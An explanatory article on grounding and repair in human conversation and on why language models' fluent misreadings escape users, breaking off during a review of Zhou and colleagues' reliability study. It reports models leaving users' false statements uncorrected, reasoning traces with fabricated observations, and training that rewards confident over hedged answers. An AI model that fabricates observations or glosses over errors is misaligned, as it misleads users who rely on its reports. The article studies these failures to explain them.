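# Language model errors that do not resemble human errors, and why people fail to notice when a model has misunderstood them

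## How people notice that they have been misunderstood

A language model is a computer program that generates text, and it is the main component of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Like a human listener, a model can misunderstand a request and still answer it fluently. Whether the user notices the misunderstanding depends a good deal on habits people acquire from talking to one another. Psychologists and sociologists had studied these habits for decades before chatbots were widely used, mostly in recordings of ordinary conversation.

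*Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) quotes a small misunderstanding about a house from the London-Lund corpus, a large collection of casual British conversations that researchers taped secretly in and around universities. One speaker asks who evaluates the property. The other answers that it is whoever you ask, the surveyor for the building society (a British mortgage lender). The first speaker says no, he meant who decides the asking price. The other then answers "whatever people will pay", which fits his question, and the two move on.

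The first answer was a misreading, meaning an answer to something other than what the speaker meant. A misreading can be true, as this one was, since surveyors do value houses for building societies. The speaker noticed it because the reply named the wrong sort of person. That was a cue, an observable feature of a reply from which people judge whether the other person has understood. He then started a repair, the noticing and correcting of trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Without the repair, the two would have gone on with different ideas of what they had just settled, leaving a gap in their common ground, the things that people in a conversation believe they share and know they share.

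### Grounding

Grounding is the work of establishing that a listener has understood. According to Clark and Schaefer, people look for positive evidence of understanding rather than waiting for signs of trouble, and they treat a contribution to the conversation as complete only once they have that evidence. Many earlier theories of discourse assumed that a statement joined the common ground as soon as the speaker uttered it, or at least did so unless there was some sign of trouble. Clark and Schaefer objected that the listener may not have been paying attention, may have heard "sleeping" for "leaving", or may have mistaken which woman the speaker meant, and that in each case the two people's beliefs diverge without either of them knowing.

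A contribution therefore has two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker offers an utterance for the listener to consider. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence that he believes he understands it, and the speaker has to find that evidence good enough. In another exchange from the corpus, one man asks how much Norman gets off, meaning time off. The other says "pardon", hears the question again, says "oh", and answers that it is only Friday and Monday. Clark and Schaefer remark that if he had answered "about six hundred pounds a month", he would have shown a misunderstanding that would have taken several turns to clear up. The asker can tell that his question has been understood only when he gets a suitable answer, so this short question took four turns to complete.

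Clark and Schaefer sort the evidence that a listener can give into five kinds, which they grade roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. Continued attention: the listener keeps looking and listening and shows no puzzlement.
2. A relevant next contribution: the listener goes on to whatever ought to follow, such as an answer after a question.
3. Acknowledgement: the listener nods, or says "uh huh" or "yeah".
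4. Demonstration: the listener shows what he has taken the speaker to mean, for instance with a paraphrase.
5. Display: the listener repeats the speaker's words.

The grading is only rough. Repeating a sentence word for word shows that the listener heard it, but Clark and Schaefer themselves treat hearing an utterance correctly and understanding what the speaker meant as separate states. An "uh huh" ranks above a relevant answer, although it takes no effort and a listener who has stopped following can still say it. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe the relevant next turn as "ordinarily an excellent piece of positive evidence". It is arguably worth more than its rank suggests for catching misreadings, because the content of an answer depends on how the listener took the question. But some answers fit more than one reading. If the listener in the house conversation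 had said that it depends on the neighbourhood, the reply would have suited both senses of "evaluate", and the misreading would have gone unnoticed.

When one person gives evidence of understanding, the other has to hear and understand that evidence too, which seems to start an endless chain of confirmations. Clark and Schaefer propose that the chain ends because each step needs weaker evidence than the one before. For example, a caller gives a book number, the listener repeats it, the caller says "yes", and the listener says thank you. The chain always ends in one of the two weakest kinds of evidence, continued attention or carrying on with the conversation. People often give slightly more than the minimum. In an analysis of questions and answers in the London-Lund corpus that Clark and Schaefer cite, questioners acknowledged the answer 41% of the time (36% face to face and 50% on the telephone,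 where nobody can see a nod).

People want more evidence that they have been understood when more is at stake. Clark and Schaefer's criterion is that both parties believe the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes", not perfectly. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan describes a man making an appointment, who will want strong evidence that the other person has the arrangement right if he really hates being stood up in public. Callers to British directory enquiries need every digit of a telephone number, and in calls that Clark and Brennan describe, they repeated the number back over 70% of the time. Two people can also hold different criteria in the same conversation. Clark and Brennan imagine a father who teaches a five-year-old a game and keeps testing the boy's understanding long after the boy is satisfied with it. In a casual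 exchange, where nobody asks for much evidence, a misunderstanding can therefore go unnoticed for some time.

The medium also matters, because people tend to ground in whatever way takes the least combined effort. Face to face, they share a place, see and hear each other, and can send signals while the other is still talking. Two people typing to each other on linked terminals can do none of this, though their messages still arrive promptly and in order, and they can reread the last few. Clark and Brennan point out that a listener on the telephone can say "okay" without interrupting, but a typed "okay" is hard to time and may interrupt the other person's typing. Changing speakers also takes more work, so people try to do more in each turn. Someone who types a question to a chatbot is in much the same position. Without the easiest signals of understanding, they have to judge from the content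 of the reply whether the chatbot understood them.

### Repair

The study of repair began in sociology, with researchers who transcribed recorded talk to the tenth of a second. In 1977 Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks published *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, which set out the distinctions the field still uses. They preferred the word "repair" to "correction" because much of what they found involved no mistake. For example, a speaker who stops to search for a name is making a repair, even if nothing they said was wrong. Speakers also let obvious errors pass without comment.

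In their terms, the "self" is the person whose utterance contains the trouble, and the "other" is anyone else. They also distinguish starting a repair from completing it. When a listener says "huh?" and the speaker repeats the sentence, the other has initiated the repair and the self has completed it. When a speaker searches for a name and the listener supplies it, the self has initiated the repair and the other has completed it. Speakers mostly catch and fix trouble within the turn that contains it, while listeners mostly raise it in the next turn, so the repair takes several turns. Schegloff and his co-authors reported that speakers correct themselves far more often than others correct them, though they said this was obvious from casual inspection and gave no count.

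A speaker has one more chance to notice a misunderstanding, in the third turn, after hearing the reply. In one of Schegloff and colleagues' transcripts, a woman called Annie asks which ones are closed and which ones are open. When her partner begins to point them out, she explains that she means the roads, not the shelters. The house conversation has the same form. The classification counts both as self-initiated repair because the person who asked the question also started the repair, but the reply exposed the misunderstanding. The listener cannot catch the mistake, because he believes he has understood. Schegloff later called this opportunity "the last structurally provided defense of intersubjectivity in conversation" (1992, quoted in Bensen, 2026, *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*). Intersubjectivity roughly means understanding a thing in the same way as one's partner. After the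 third turn, no point in the conversation is set aside for discovering the mistake.

Listeners very often signal a problem with what someone has just said. For *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) filmed informal conversations among families and friends in 12 languages from 8 language families, including English, Mandarin, Lao, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. They counted every such signal in 48.5 hours of talk and found 2,053, about one every 1.4 minutes. Excluding repeated attempts to resolve the same problem, 95% of the signals came within 4.13 minutes of the previous one.

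The same three types of signal appeared in all 12 languages and together made up 92% of cases on average. An open request ("huh?") leaves the speaker to work out what went wrong. A restricted request ("who?") identifies the part that needs fixing. A restricted offer ("she had a boy?") gives an interpretation for the speaker to confirm. People generally chose the most specific type they could. The estimated probability of an open request was 39% in ordinary conditions, 78% when noise had covered the utterance, and 76% when the listener had been busy with something else. When a first attempt failed, people became more specific on the next. The signal and the fix together were on average no longer than the utterance they repaired.

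The restricted offer is the most effective at exposing a misreading, because it shows the listener's interpretation before anyone acts on it. It is also a clear example of what dialogue researchers call a grounding act, a category that includes acknowledgements, clarifying questions and follow-up questions. The figure of one signal every 1.4 minutes covers only trouble that the listener noticed. It excludes third-turn repairs like Annie's and misunderstandings that neither party discovered, which nobody has counted.

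The people in that sample also knew each other well, but strangers working together do much the same. In *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game*, Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded 11.5 hours of conversation between 18 pairs of strangers solving puzzles in the video game Portal 2. The players had to discuss places and objects in a three-dimensional world that each saw from a different point of view, and they cleared up misunderstandings by asking for clarification and correcting themselves. In one scene, a player gives directions without saying what they refer to, and the partner has to ask. Repair appears to work less well in writing. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* reports that people there also often initiate repairs, but that many remain incomplete.

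### Hesitation and the feeling of another's knowing

Speakers also give away how sure they are. In *On the Course of Answering Questions* (1993), Smith and Clark asked people factual questions in a conversational setting. Afterwards the participants rated how strongly they felt that they would recognise the right answer to each question, then took a multiple-choice test that showed whether they did. Psychologists call this sense that an answer is somewhere in memory the feeling of knowing. When it was weak, people took longer to answer, and they more often said "uh" or "um", hedged, or let their voice rise as if asking a question. But when people failed to answer, they said "I don't know" quickly if they felt they had no idea, and slowly if they felt that the answer was close.

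Listeners use these signs to judge what a speaker knows. Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, repeated the first study and then played recorded responses to a new group of people, who judged how likely each speaker was to know the right answer. Rising intonation and a longer delay made an answer seem less secure, but a longer delay before "I don't know" made listeners think the speaker was more likely to recognise the answer on seeing it. Fillers such as "um" also affected the ratings.

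Inferring what a speaker knows from his hesitation can go wrong at each step, though. His hesitation reflects his own feeling of knowing, which is an imperfect guide. According to Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), that feeling predicts with intermediate accuracy whether people will later recognise an answer they could not recall. The signs are also harder to agree on outside the laboratory. When four annotators labelled 176 utterances from the Portal recordings, their agreement on how uncertain the speaker was came to 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Tomlin and colleagues found that access to the sound and video did not raise it. The annotators agreed much better on whether a speaker had got the message across, at 0.68 from the transcript alone.

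Hesitation helps an asker notice shaky answers, but it shows only doubt that the speaker is aware of. Someone who misunderstands a question, but knows the answer to the question they think they heard, has no reason to hesitate. To notice this kind of mistake, the asker has to rely on whether the answer seems relevant to what they asked.

### The expectation that mistakes cluster

People also use one mistake to predict others. They expect someone who fails an easy question to fail harder ones on the same subject, and someone who answers a hard one to manage the easy ones. Few managers, for example, would give the quarterly accounts to a new colleague who couldn't say what a percentage is. This expectation is reasonable because the harder parts of a subject usually build on the simpler ones, and people tend to learn them in that order. Examiners use the same pattern in computerised adaptive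 tests, which choose each question based on the candidate's previous answers and can therefore estimate ability with far fewer questions than a full paper would need. Experts do make slips in simple arithmetic, and self-taught people have odd gaps, but the pattern holds well enough that a few answers give a fair idea of what a person can do.

In conversation, people also use one reply to judge what else the listener is likely to understand. A badly wrong reply makes a speaker slow down, use simpler words and check more often, while a sensible reply to a difficult question makes the speaker stop checking the simple things. People's mistakes tend to be close to the right answer, which makes them easier to diagnose. The person who named the surveyor had picked a neighbouring sense of "evaluate", so the asker could see at once which word had misled her and rephrase the question. To use replies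 as evidence, people need some sense of what is hard and what is easy, and they seem to base it largely on their own experience. There is some experimental evidence that listeners who hear a speaker hesitate judge what the speaker would find difficult by what they would find difficult themselves, and fail to adjust for what the speaker knows.

### What a language model is

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At each position in the text, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The program thus minimises the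 average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens). To write a reply, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. After this first stage of training, a model is good at continuing almost any kind of text, but it may well continue a question with more questions instead of an answer.

Developers then train the model to behave as an assistant. They usually begin with sample conversations containing the sort of reply they want. Next, people compare different replies to the same request and mark which they prefer. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict those preferences and adjust the language model towards replies that score well. More recently, developers have added much more training on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics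 problems with known answers and code that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and the training makes the successful ones more likely. Models trained this way often write out long intermediate working before answering.

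## Why a language model's errors and its fluency need not follow the human pattern

### How much a cue is worth

A cue is evidence of understanding only if it appears more often when the other party has understood than when he hasn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts this exactly:

posterior odds of understanding = prior odds × P(cue | understood) / P(cue | misunderstood)

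The prior odds are the odds, before the reply arrives, that the other party has understood. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is how often the cue appears after understanding divided by how often it appears after misunderstanding. A cue with a ratio of 6 multiplies the odds by 6, and a cue with a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, even if it looks reassuring.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person understands 80 out of every 100 requests, and gives a fluent and relevant reply to 90% of those he understands and 15% of those he misunderstands. The asker then gets 72 fluent replies based on understanding and 3 based on a misreading, so a fluent reply raises the asker's belief that the request was understood from 0.8 to 0.96. If a language model also understands 80 requests out of 100, but replies fluently to 98% of those and to 90% of the rest, the asker gets about 78 fluent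 replies based on understanding and 18 based on a misreading. A fluent reply is only about 1.09 times as likely when the model has understood the request as when it hasn't, so it raises the asker's belief only to about 0.81.

A user who judges the model by the standards that work for the person will expect one in 25 of its fluent replies to rest on a misunderstanding, but the actual figure is nearly one in five. The model and the person misunderstand equally often in this example, so the formula gives no reason to think that models are worse at understanding. A model that understood 97% of requests would have a smaller share of misunderstandings among its fluent replies than the person does, even though its fluency would still be almost no evidence that it had understood.

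People usually rely on several cues at once to judge whether the other party has understood them. Multiplying the cues' likelihood ratios is correct only if the cues are independent, given whether the other party has understood. A model's good grammar, orderly layout and assured tone all come from the same training and tend to appear together, so together they may be little better as evidence than one of them alone. The content of a reply is better evidence. The answer about the surveyor in the house conversation would have been just as revealing if a machine had written it.

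### Earlier statements of the problem

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program whose fluency was almost no evidence of understanding. It searched the user's sentence for a keyword, rearranged the words around it by a fixed rule and printed the result, often as a question. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose that role because when a therapist answers a remark about a boat trip with "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is some purpose in the question rather than concluding that the therapist knows nothing about boats. Weizenbaum noted that ELIZA had so far worked by concealing its lack of understanding, and he thought a useful conversational program would have to reveal it instead.

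Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed pairs of people using an unfamiliar photocopier with a built-in help system, a study she described in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). The copier could register a pressed button or an opened cover, but it could not detect the users' conversation or their puzzlement. Sometimes a mistaken action registered as the correct one. The copier then displayed the next instruction, and the users took this as a sign that they were on the right track. In Clark and Schaefer's terms, the copier had produced a relevant next contribution without any understanding behind it. A chatbot receives much more information, since it gets whatever the user types, but it also can't detect a frown or a muttered remark.

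Bender, Gebru and two co-authors applied a similar argument to language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). When people interpret what someone says, they rely on their idea of what that person believes and intends. They cannot help doing the same with a model's text, which according to the paper has no intention behind it. They therefore supply part of the coherence they find.

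Others dispute this account of what models lack. In *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell cites OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who argues that predicting the next word well requires understanding the world. The argument about cues does not depend on who is right, because a system could understand a great deal and still write equally good prose when it misunderstood a request.

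### Why a misreading can still read well

One explanation is that language models are trained to predict the next word. Almost all the text developers use is well formed, so grammar, tone and the usual structure of an answer appear in an enormous number of examples, while the right reading of an unusual question may depend on only a few. Training also rewards relevance, because replies in real documents mostly fit the questions before them, and a model that had not learned this would predict badly. But nothing in the training makes a model's prose worse when it misunderstands a question.

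That argument rests on how training works, but Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, measured something close to it. He gave 38 language models sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without a red herring, a short passage that looks relevant but does not affect the answer. The red herring lowered the probability of a correct final answer by 12.3 percentage points. When he asked for an explanation, the share of replies with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%. Yet the share that contained an explanation fell only from 93.2% to 92.4%, and the share in which the answer followed from the reasoning shown fell only from 85.9% to 84.6%. A reader who checked only that a reply contained an explanation and that the answer followed from it would have noticed almost no difference. The models also rated the problems as easier, on average, when the red herring was present.

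Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with the red herring, and Akimitsu found no detectable difference between models with and without a reasoning mode. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not reduce the red herring's effect. When he posed the same problem five times, models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models varied their answers. Repeating a question may therefore expose a mistake in a reasoning model but not in a model without a reasoning mode.

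The study is a preprint by a single author, and another language model graded the replies, although a second grading model agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample of 2,750. Some of the wrong answers will also be mistakes in the working rather than misreadings. The Yale Review gives a simpler problem, taken from work by researchers at Apple, that shows how irrelevant detail can cause a misreading. Oliver picks kiwis on three days, five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average, and the question is how many kiwis he has. Anyone who subtracts the five small ones has misread the question, even if the arithmetic is correct.

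Training on human preferences can remove another cue, the hedge. This training uses a second model, called a reward model, to score replies. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that plain statements scored highest, with an average of 4.03, followed by statements expressing certainty, at 0.82, and then statements expressing doubt. The people whose choices feed such training also disliked expressions of doubt, but they did not favour expressions of certainty, which were slightly more common in the replies they rejected than in those they chose.

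*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested preferred replies that stated high confidence, some much more than others. The tendency was still present in *One Bias After Another* (2026), where reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer included an expression of uncertainty. A correction reduced the bias in all the models tested. However, more hedging would mainly help users spot uncertain answers, not confident misreadings of their requests.

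Users also miss a sign of trouble when a model does not correct their mistakes. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) presented eight models with false statements, first alone and then inside a routine task. Models often let a statement pass during the task even though they had corrected it alone, at rates from 19.3% to 89.6%. Even models that knew the facts well enough to correct up to 99.0% of the statements alone let many pass during the task. A colleague who knew that a figure in a memo was wrong would probably mention it while editing the memo, so a user may take a model's silence as agreement.

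Long visible reasoning can mislead in the same way. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined models' attempts at interactive visual puzzles and traced each failure to one wrong belief, such as a misread screen. In one puzzle, a model worked out where a falling block would land, stated the answer, and then submitted the cell it had chosen at the start. Among failed attempts, the share with fabricated observations rose from 58% in the quarter with the shortest reasoning to 85% in the quarter with the longest. Harder puzzles may account for some of that rise, but longer reasoning was no sign that the model had checked the screen.

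### Why errors fall in unfamiliar places

The likeliest text is sometimes the wrong answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, derived a prediction from this by treating a model's task as finding the output that is most probable given the input. By Bayes' rule, that is the output for which

P(input | output) × P(output)

is largest. The first factor measures how well an output fits the input, and the second how common the output is as a piece of text. In a task with only one correct answer, the first factor should settle the matter alone, because every other output has a value of zero. A trained model only estimates these probabilities, though, so several outputs will usually keep some chance, and the more common text then has an advantage. McCoy and his co-authors do not claim that models carry out this calculation, only that they should behave as if they did.

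Suppose, with invented figures again, that a model is decoding a secret message and has two candidates left. The letters favour the correct one by 5 to 1, but the wrong one is 20 times more common in English, so the combined odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the wrong one. A person who moves each letter back by the right number of places can ignore how likely the sentence is.

The main test used shift ciphers, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The researchers took 100 sentences from an online news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less probable versions by swapping in unlikely words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and still less probable ones by shuffling the words. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was unlikely.

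Some of the wrong answers were good English. In one case the correct decoding was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", and GPT-4 gave "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which a reader without the key would have no reason to doubt. A person who miscounted a letter would be more likely to produce a misspelling, which anyone could see.

How common the task is also mattered. A shift of 13 is widespread online because people use it to hide puzzle hints and spoilers, and GPT-4 did much better with it than with a shift of 2, which is no harder but far rarer. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. A person who could do one of these sums could almost certainly do the other, so a tester who had seen the first done correctly would have no reason to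 ask the second. McCoy and colleagues stress that they are comparing what is easier and harder for a model, not listing what models cannot do.

Reasoning models reduced these effects in later tests but did not remove them. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the experiments on a preview version of o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did much better than older models on rare tasks, and formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as reliably as from the first. But on a harder sorting task, where all the words began with the same letter, it was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

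Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found a similar pattern in GPT-4o. When the prompt let it write out its working, the model decoded every message in ordinary English words shifted by 3 letters, but only 68% of those shifted by 9. With nonsense words, it decoded 28% at a shift of 3. Musawi and Lu attribute the difference to memory of training examples. When they asked GPT-4o to write a decoding program instead, the program worked every time, although the model often got the answer wrong when it answered directly.

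They also noticed that two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, kept questioning their decodings of nonsense words because the result did not look like English. DeepSeek-R1 did this even on one message that it had decoded correctly. In that case its doubt came from how strange the text looked rather than how likely it was to be wrong, so a user who took hesitation as a sign of error, as people usually do, would have distrusted a right answer.

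GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1 are now several generations old, and a current model that can run code can decode any such cipher with a short program. The experiments still show that a model's difficulties can depend on things a person would not think of.

One source of errors that people don't make is the way the software divides text into tokens. A model receives a number for each token instead of its letters. Tasks that are trivial for anyone looking at a page, such as counting the letters in a word, therefore require the model to have learned the spelling that goes with each number. This is a common explanation for chatbots' mistakes with letters, but it is only a partial one. When McCoy and his co-authors asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token, the models got 99.8% and 99.9% right, respectively, yet both still failed at ciphers.

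Uneven training data is probably a more general cause. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted examples of two artificial tasks, a comparison and a form of addition, into a large body of training text at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. So a model's ability to do a task may depend on the model's size and how often the task came up in training, as well as on how hard people find it. Models can also mistake an unfamiliar task for a familiar one. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 attempts by two 2026 models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, at video games without instructions. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, the arcade game with a ball and a wall of bricks, and wasted its moves as a result. Both models scored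 below 1% on those games, which newer models play far better.

### A puzzle solver that fails the easiest puzzles

Aatish Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, shows the effect of training data with a small experiment that is simple enough to follow from start to finish. He trained a model to solve the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He invented a language of 17 tokens, one for each tile, one for the empty square and one to mark the end. Each sentence gives the starting board in 16 tokens, then the tile to move at each step, then the end mark.

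Bhatia generated a million random puzzle boards, solved each with a conventional algorithm, and trained a small language model to imitate the solutions. He then tested the model on 3,000 boards that were not in its training data. It matched the algorithm's moves exactly on 2,996 boards, solved two with different moves, and failed on two. It could not have done this by memorisation, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements.

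He then gave it a board that was one move from the solution. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It failed in much the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce the end mark. It had assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

This happened because of how Bhatia chose the boards. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would probably include none that close. The model had produced the last move of a puzzle many times, but always after a long run of earlier moves. It had never, or almost never, had to start one move from the solution. A child who has finished a few puzzles doesn't need to learn the last move as a separate skill.

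The experiment shows that a model can do very well on hard cases and very badly on easy ones, with high confidence in both, but not how often this happens with chatbots. Bhatia's training data contained hardly any easy boards, whereas the web is full of simple arithmetic, everyday facts and beginners' guides. People often write a lot about what they find easy, so a chatbot's training data should cover many easy tasks. A chatbot's errors should therefore match what people find difficult to some extent, with exceptions where something easy is rarely written down.

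### Jagged intelligence and the claim that errors are scattered

Researchers call this mixture of strength and weakness "jagged intelligence". The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* credits the term to Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, who wrote in 2024 that some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically, "and it's not always obvious which is which". He contrasted this with people, whose abilities tend to improve together as they grow up.

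The newspaper gives an example of an error that is also a misreading of the user's request. Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk, which is sensible advice for travelling 50 metres but would not get the car to the shop.

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that people's mistakes cluster at the edges of what they know and often come with an admission of ignorance. Someone who gets calculus wrong, for example, is also likely to say "I don't know" to questions about calculus. Language models' mistakes, they argue, come at seemingly random times and are spread more evenly across subjects. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats,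 and it will sound equally confident either way.

Schneier and Sanders offer this as an observation, without measurements. They also list ways in which models behave rather like people. The wording of a question affects a model's answers, as it affects answers to opinion polls. Some models recall the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. Models also tend to fall back on familiar names, as people do when they say the first thing that comes to mind. The cipher experiments also cast doubt on the word "random", because the researchers had predicted where GPT-4 would make mistakes, even though those mistakes looked arbitrary to anyone judging difficulty by human standards.

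If the claim is strictly true and mistakes fall evenly across everything a model knows, its error rate should be the same on questions people find easy as on questions they find hard. In a weaker version, the error rate would rise with difficulty but stay above zero even on the easiest questions. Users would then be right to expect more mistakes on hard questions, but wrong to stop checking the easy ones. Both predictions can be checked, and Zhou and colleagues had already compared models' performance with human difficulty, question by question, in 2024.

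The other prediction is that confident replies should be wrong as often as hesitant ones, so confidence would have a likelihood ratio of 1. This prediction applies only to the wording users see, and a model's internal probabilities might still separate good answers from bad ones. Neither prediction covers the kind of mistake a model makes, such as a potemkin, in which the model explains a concept correctly and then fails to use it.

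## Tests against human difficulty: where models fail on what people find easy

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, collected about 4.2 million answers from 32 models. The models did worse on questions that people find harder, so their errors were not spread evenly across difficulty levels, at least for the models and tasks tested. However, the researchers found almost no range of questions so easy that a model made no mistakes.

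### How the study measured difficulty

The models were ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific project, all dating from 2020 to 2023. Seventeen were raw models, trained only to continue text. The other fifteen had further training to follow instructions, often with human feedback. All 32 answered the same five sets of questions.

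| Test | Task | Questions | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | 2,341 | How little known the city is |
| Science | Multiple choice, from basic to graduate level | About 1,540 | People's ratings |
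| Transforms | Rework a given text, such as an agenda or an email address | 730 | Length of the text and amount of change |

To put the five tests on one scale, the researchers ran a survey called S1. Participants recruited online answered some of the questions and estimated how likely people were to get them wrong. The researchers kept the measures of difficulty that best matched these estimates and converted each to a score from 0 to 100, the failure rate participants would expect of an average person. Adding 24427 and 7120 scored 35, unscrambling "ngiotuq" scored 50, and naming the largest city within 27 km of Toronto scored 92.

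The researchers asked each model every question in 15 wordings, drawn from sources such as textbooks, exams and the internet. A program then classified the replies as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant replies were those that refused, hedged or otherwise failed to answer, including irrelevant text.

### Difficulty predicts errors, but easy questions still go wrong

All the models were less accurate on questions that people find harder, and the correlation was high in every case except BLOOM on addition. Someone who knows what people find hard can therefore predict fairly well which questions a model is more likely to get wrong.

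Models that solved some very hard questions also failed some very easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct on the easiest questions, after science scores were adjusted for lucky guesses. GPT-4 did better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 made almost no mistakes up to medium difficulty.

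A model's errors can correlate highly with human difficulty even when the model fails some easy questions. In an invented example, two models take a test with five equal bands of difficulty, and each gets 54% of the questions right overall.

| Model | Easiest | Second | Third | Fourth | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 85% | 75% | 55% | 35% | 20% |
| Threshold | 100% | 100% | 70% | 0% | 0% |

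The gradual model's accuracy falls from each difficulty band to the next, so the rank correlation between accuracy and difficulty is −1, the strongest possible. It still fails 15% of the easiest questions. The threshold model answers every question correctly up to a point in the middle band and none beyond it. Its rank correlation is slightly weaker, at −0.95, because its accuracy is the same in some bands. But only users of the threshold model could safely stop checking the easy answers.

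Difficulty concordance measures how close a model comes to being right on every question up to some level of difficulty and wrong on every question above it. When accuracy falls along a smooth S-shaped curve as difficulty rises, the measure equals the curve's steepest slope, *x*, which Zhou and colleagues convert to a score out of 100 with the formula 100*x*/(*x* + 1). The instruction-tuned models had lower concordance than the raw models, even though they answered more questions correctly.

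Zhou and colleagues suggest that this follows from what developers aim for. A correct answer to an easy question raises a benchmark score as much as a correct answer to a hard one, so developers have no special reason to secure the easy ones first. Larger collections of training text may also contain more difficult examples, which then count for more in training than the simple ones. The study tested neither explanation, though the second would fit Bhatia's puzzle solver, which failed on nearly finished boards because its training data contained hardly any.

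The wording of a question mattered too. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that fails at "Add 3913 and 92" but gets the same sum right when the user types "3913 + 92 =". Instruction-tuned models were generally less sensitive to wording than raw ones, but some sensitivity remained at every level of difficulty. With a few wordings, models did better than average on hard questions and worse than average on easy ones. A user who settled on such a wording after it worked on a hard question would get more wrong answers to easy ones.

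### Wrong answers in place of no answer

The instruction-tuned models gave more correct answers than the raw models, but also more wrong ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question.

In an invented example, an older model answers 40% of questions correctly and 20% wrongly, and avoids the other 40%. A newer one answers 60% correctly and 38% wrongly, and avoids 2%. The newer model answers more questions correctly, but the answers a user gets from it are right only 61% of the time, compared with 67% for the older model.

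Much of the raw models' avoidance consisted of text that was not an answer, such as an irrelevant continuation of the question, so these models should not be considered more honest. Among the instruction-tuned models, more of the remaining avoidance consisted of replies such as "I don't know", which Zhou and colleagues count as progress. But users could easily recognize an irrelevant continuation as a failure, and they lost that cue when models began to produce plausible wrong answers instead.

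Zhou and colleagues found only weak links between avoidance and difficulty, in a few combinations of model and test, so avoidance was less useful than it would be if models avoided mainly the questions they were likely to get wrong. As the questions got harder, the models mostly gave more wrong answers, whereas a person taking a quiz would probably say "I don't know" more often.

### Where people caught the mistakes

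A model can be safe to use even if it makes mistakes, as long as its users catch them. The researchers therefore ran a second survey, S2, in which participants judged model replies to questions as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The dangerous outcome was a participant accepting a wrong answer as correct.

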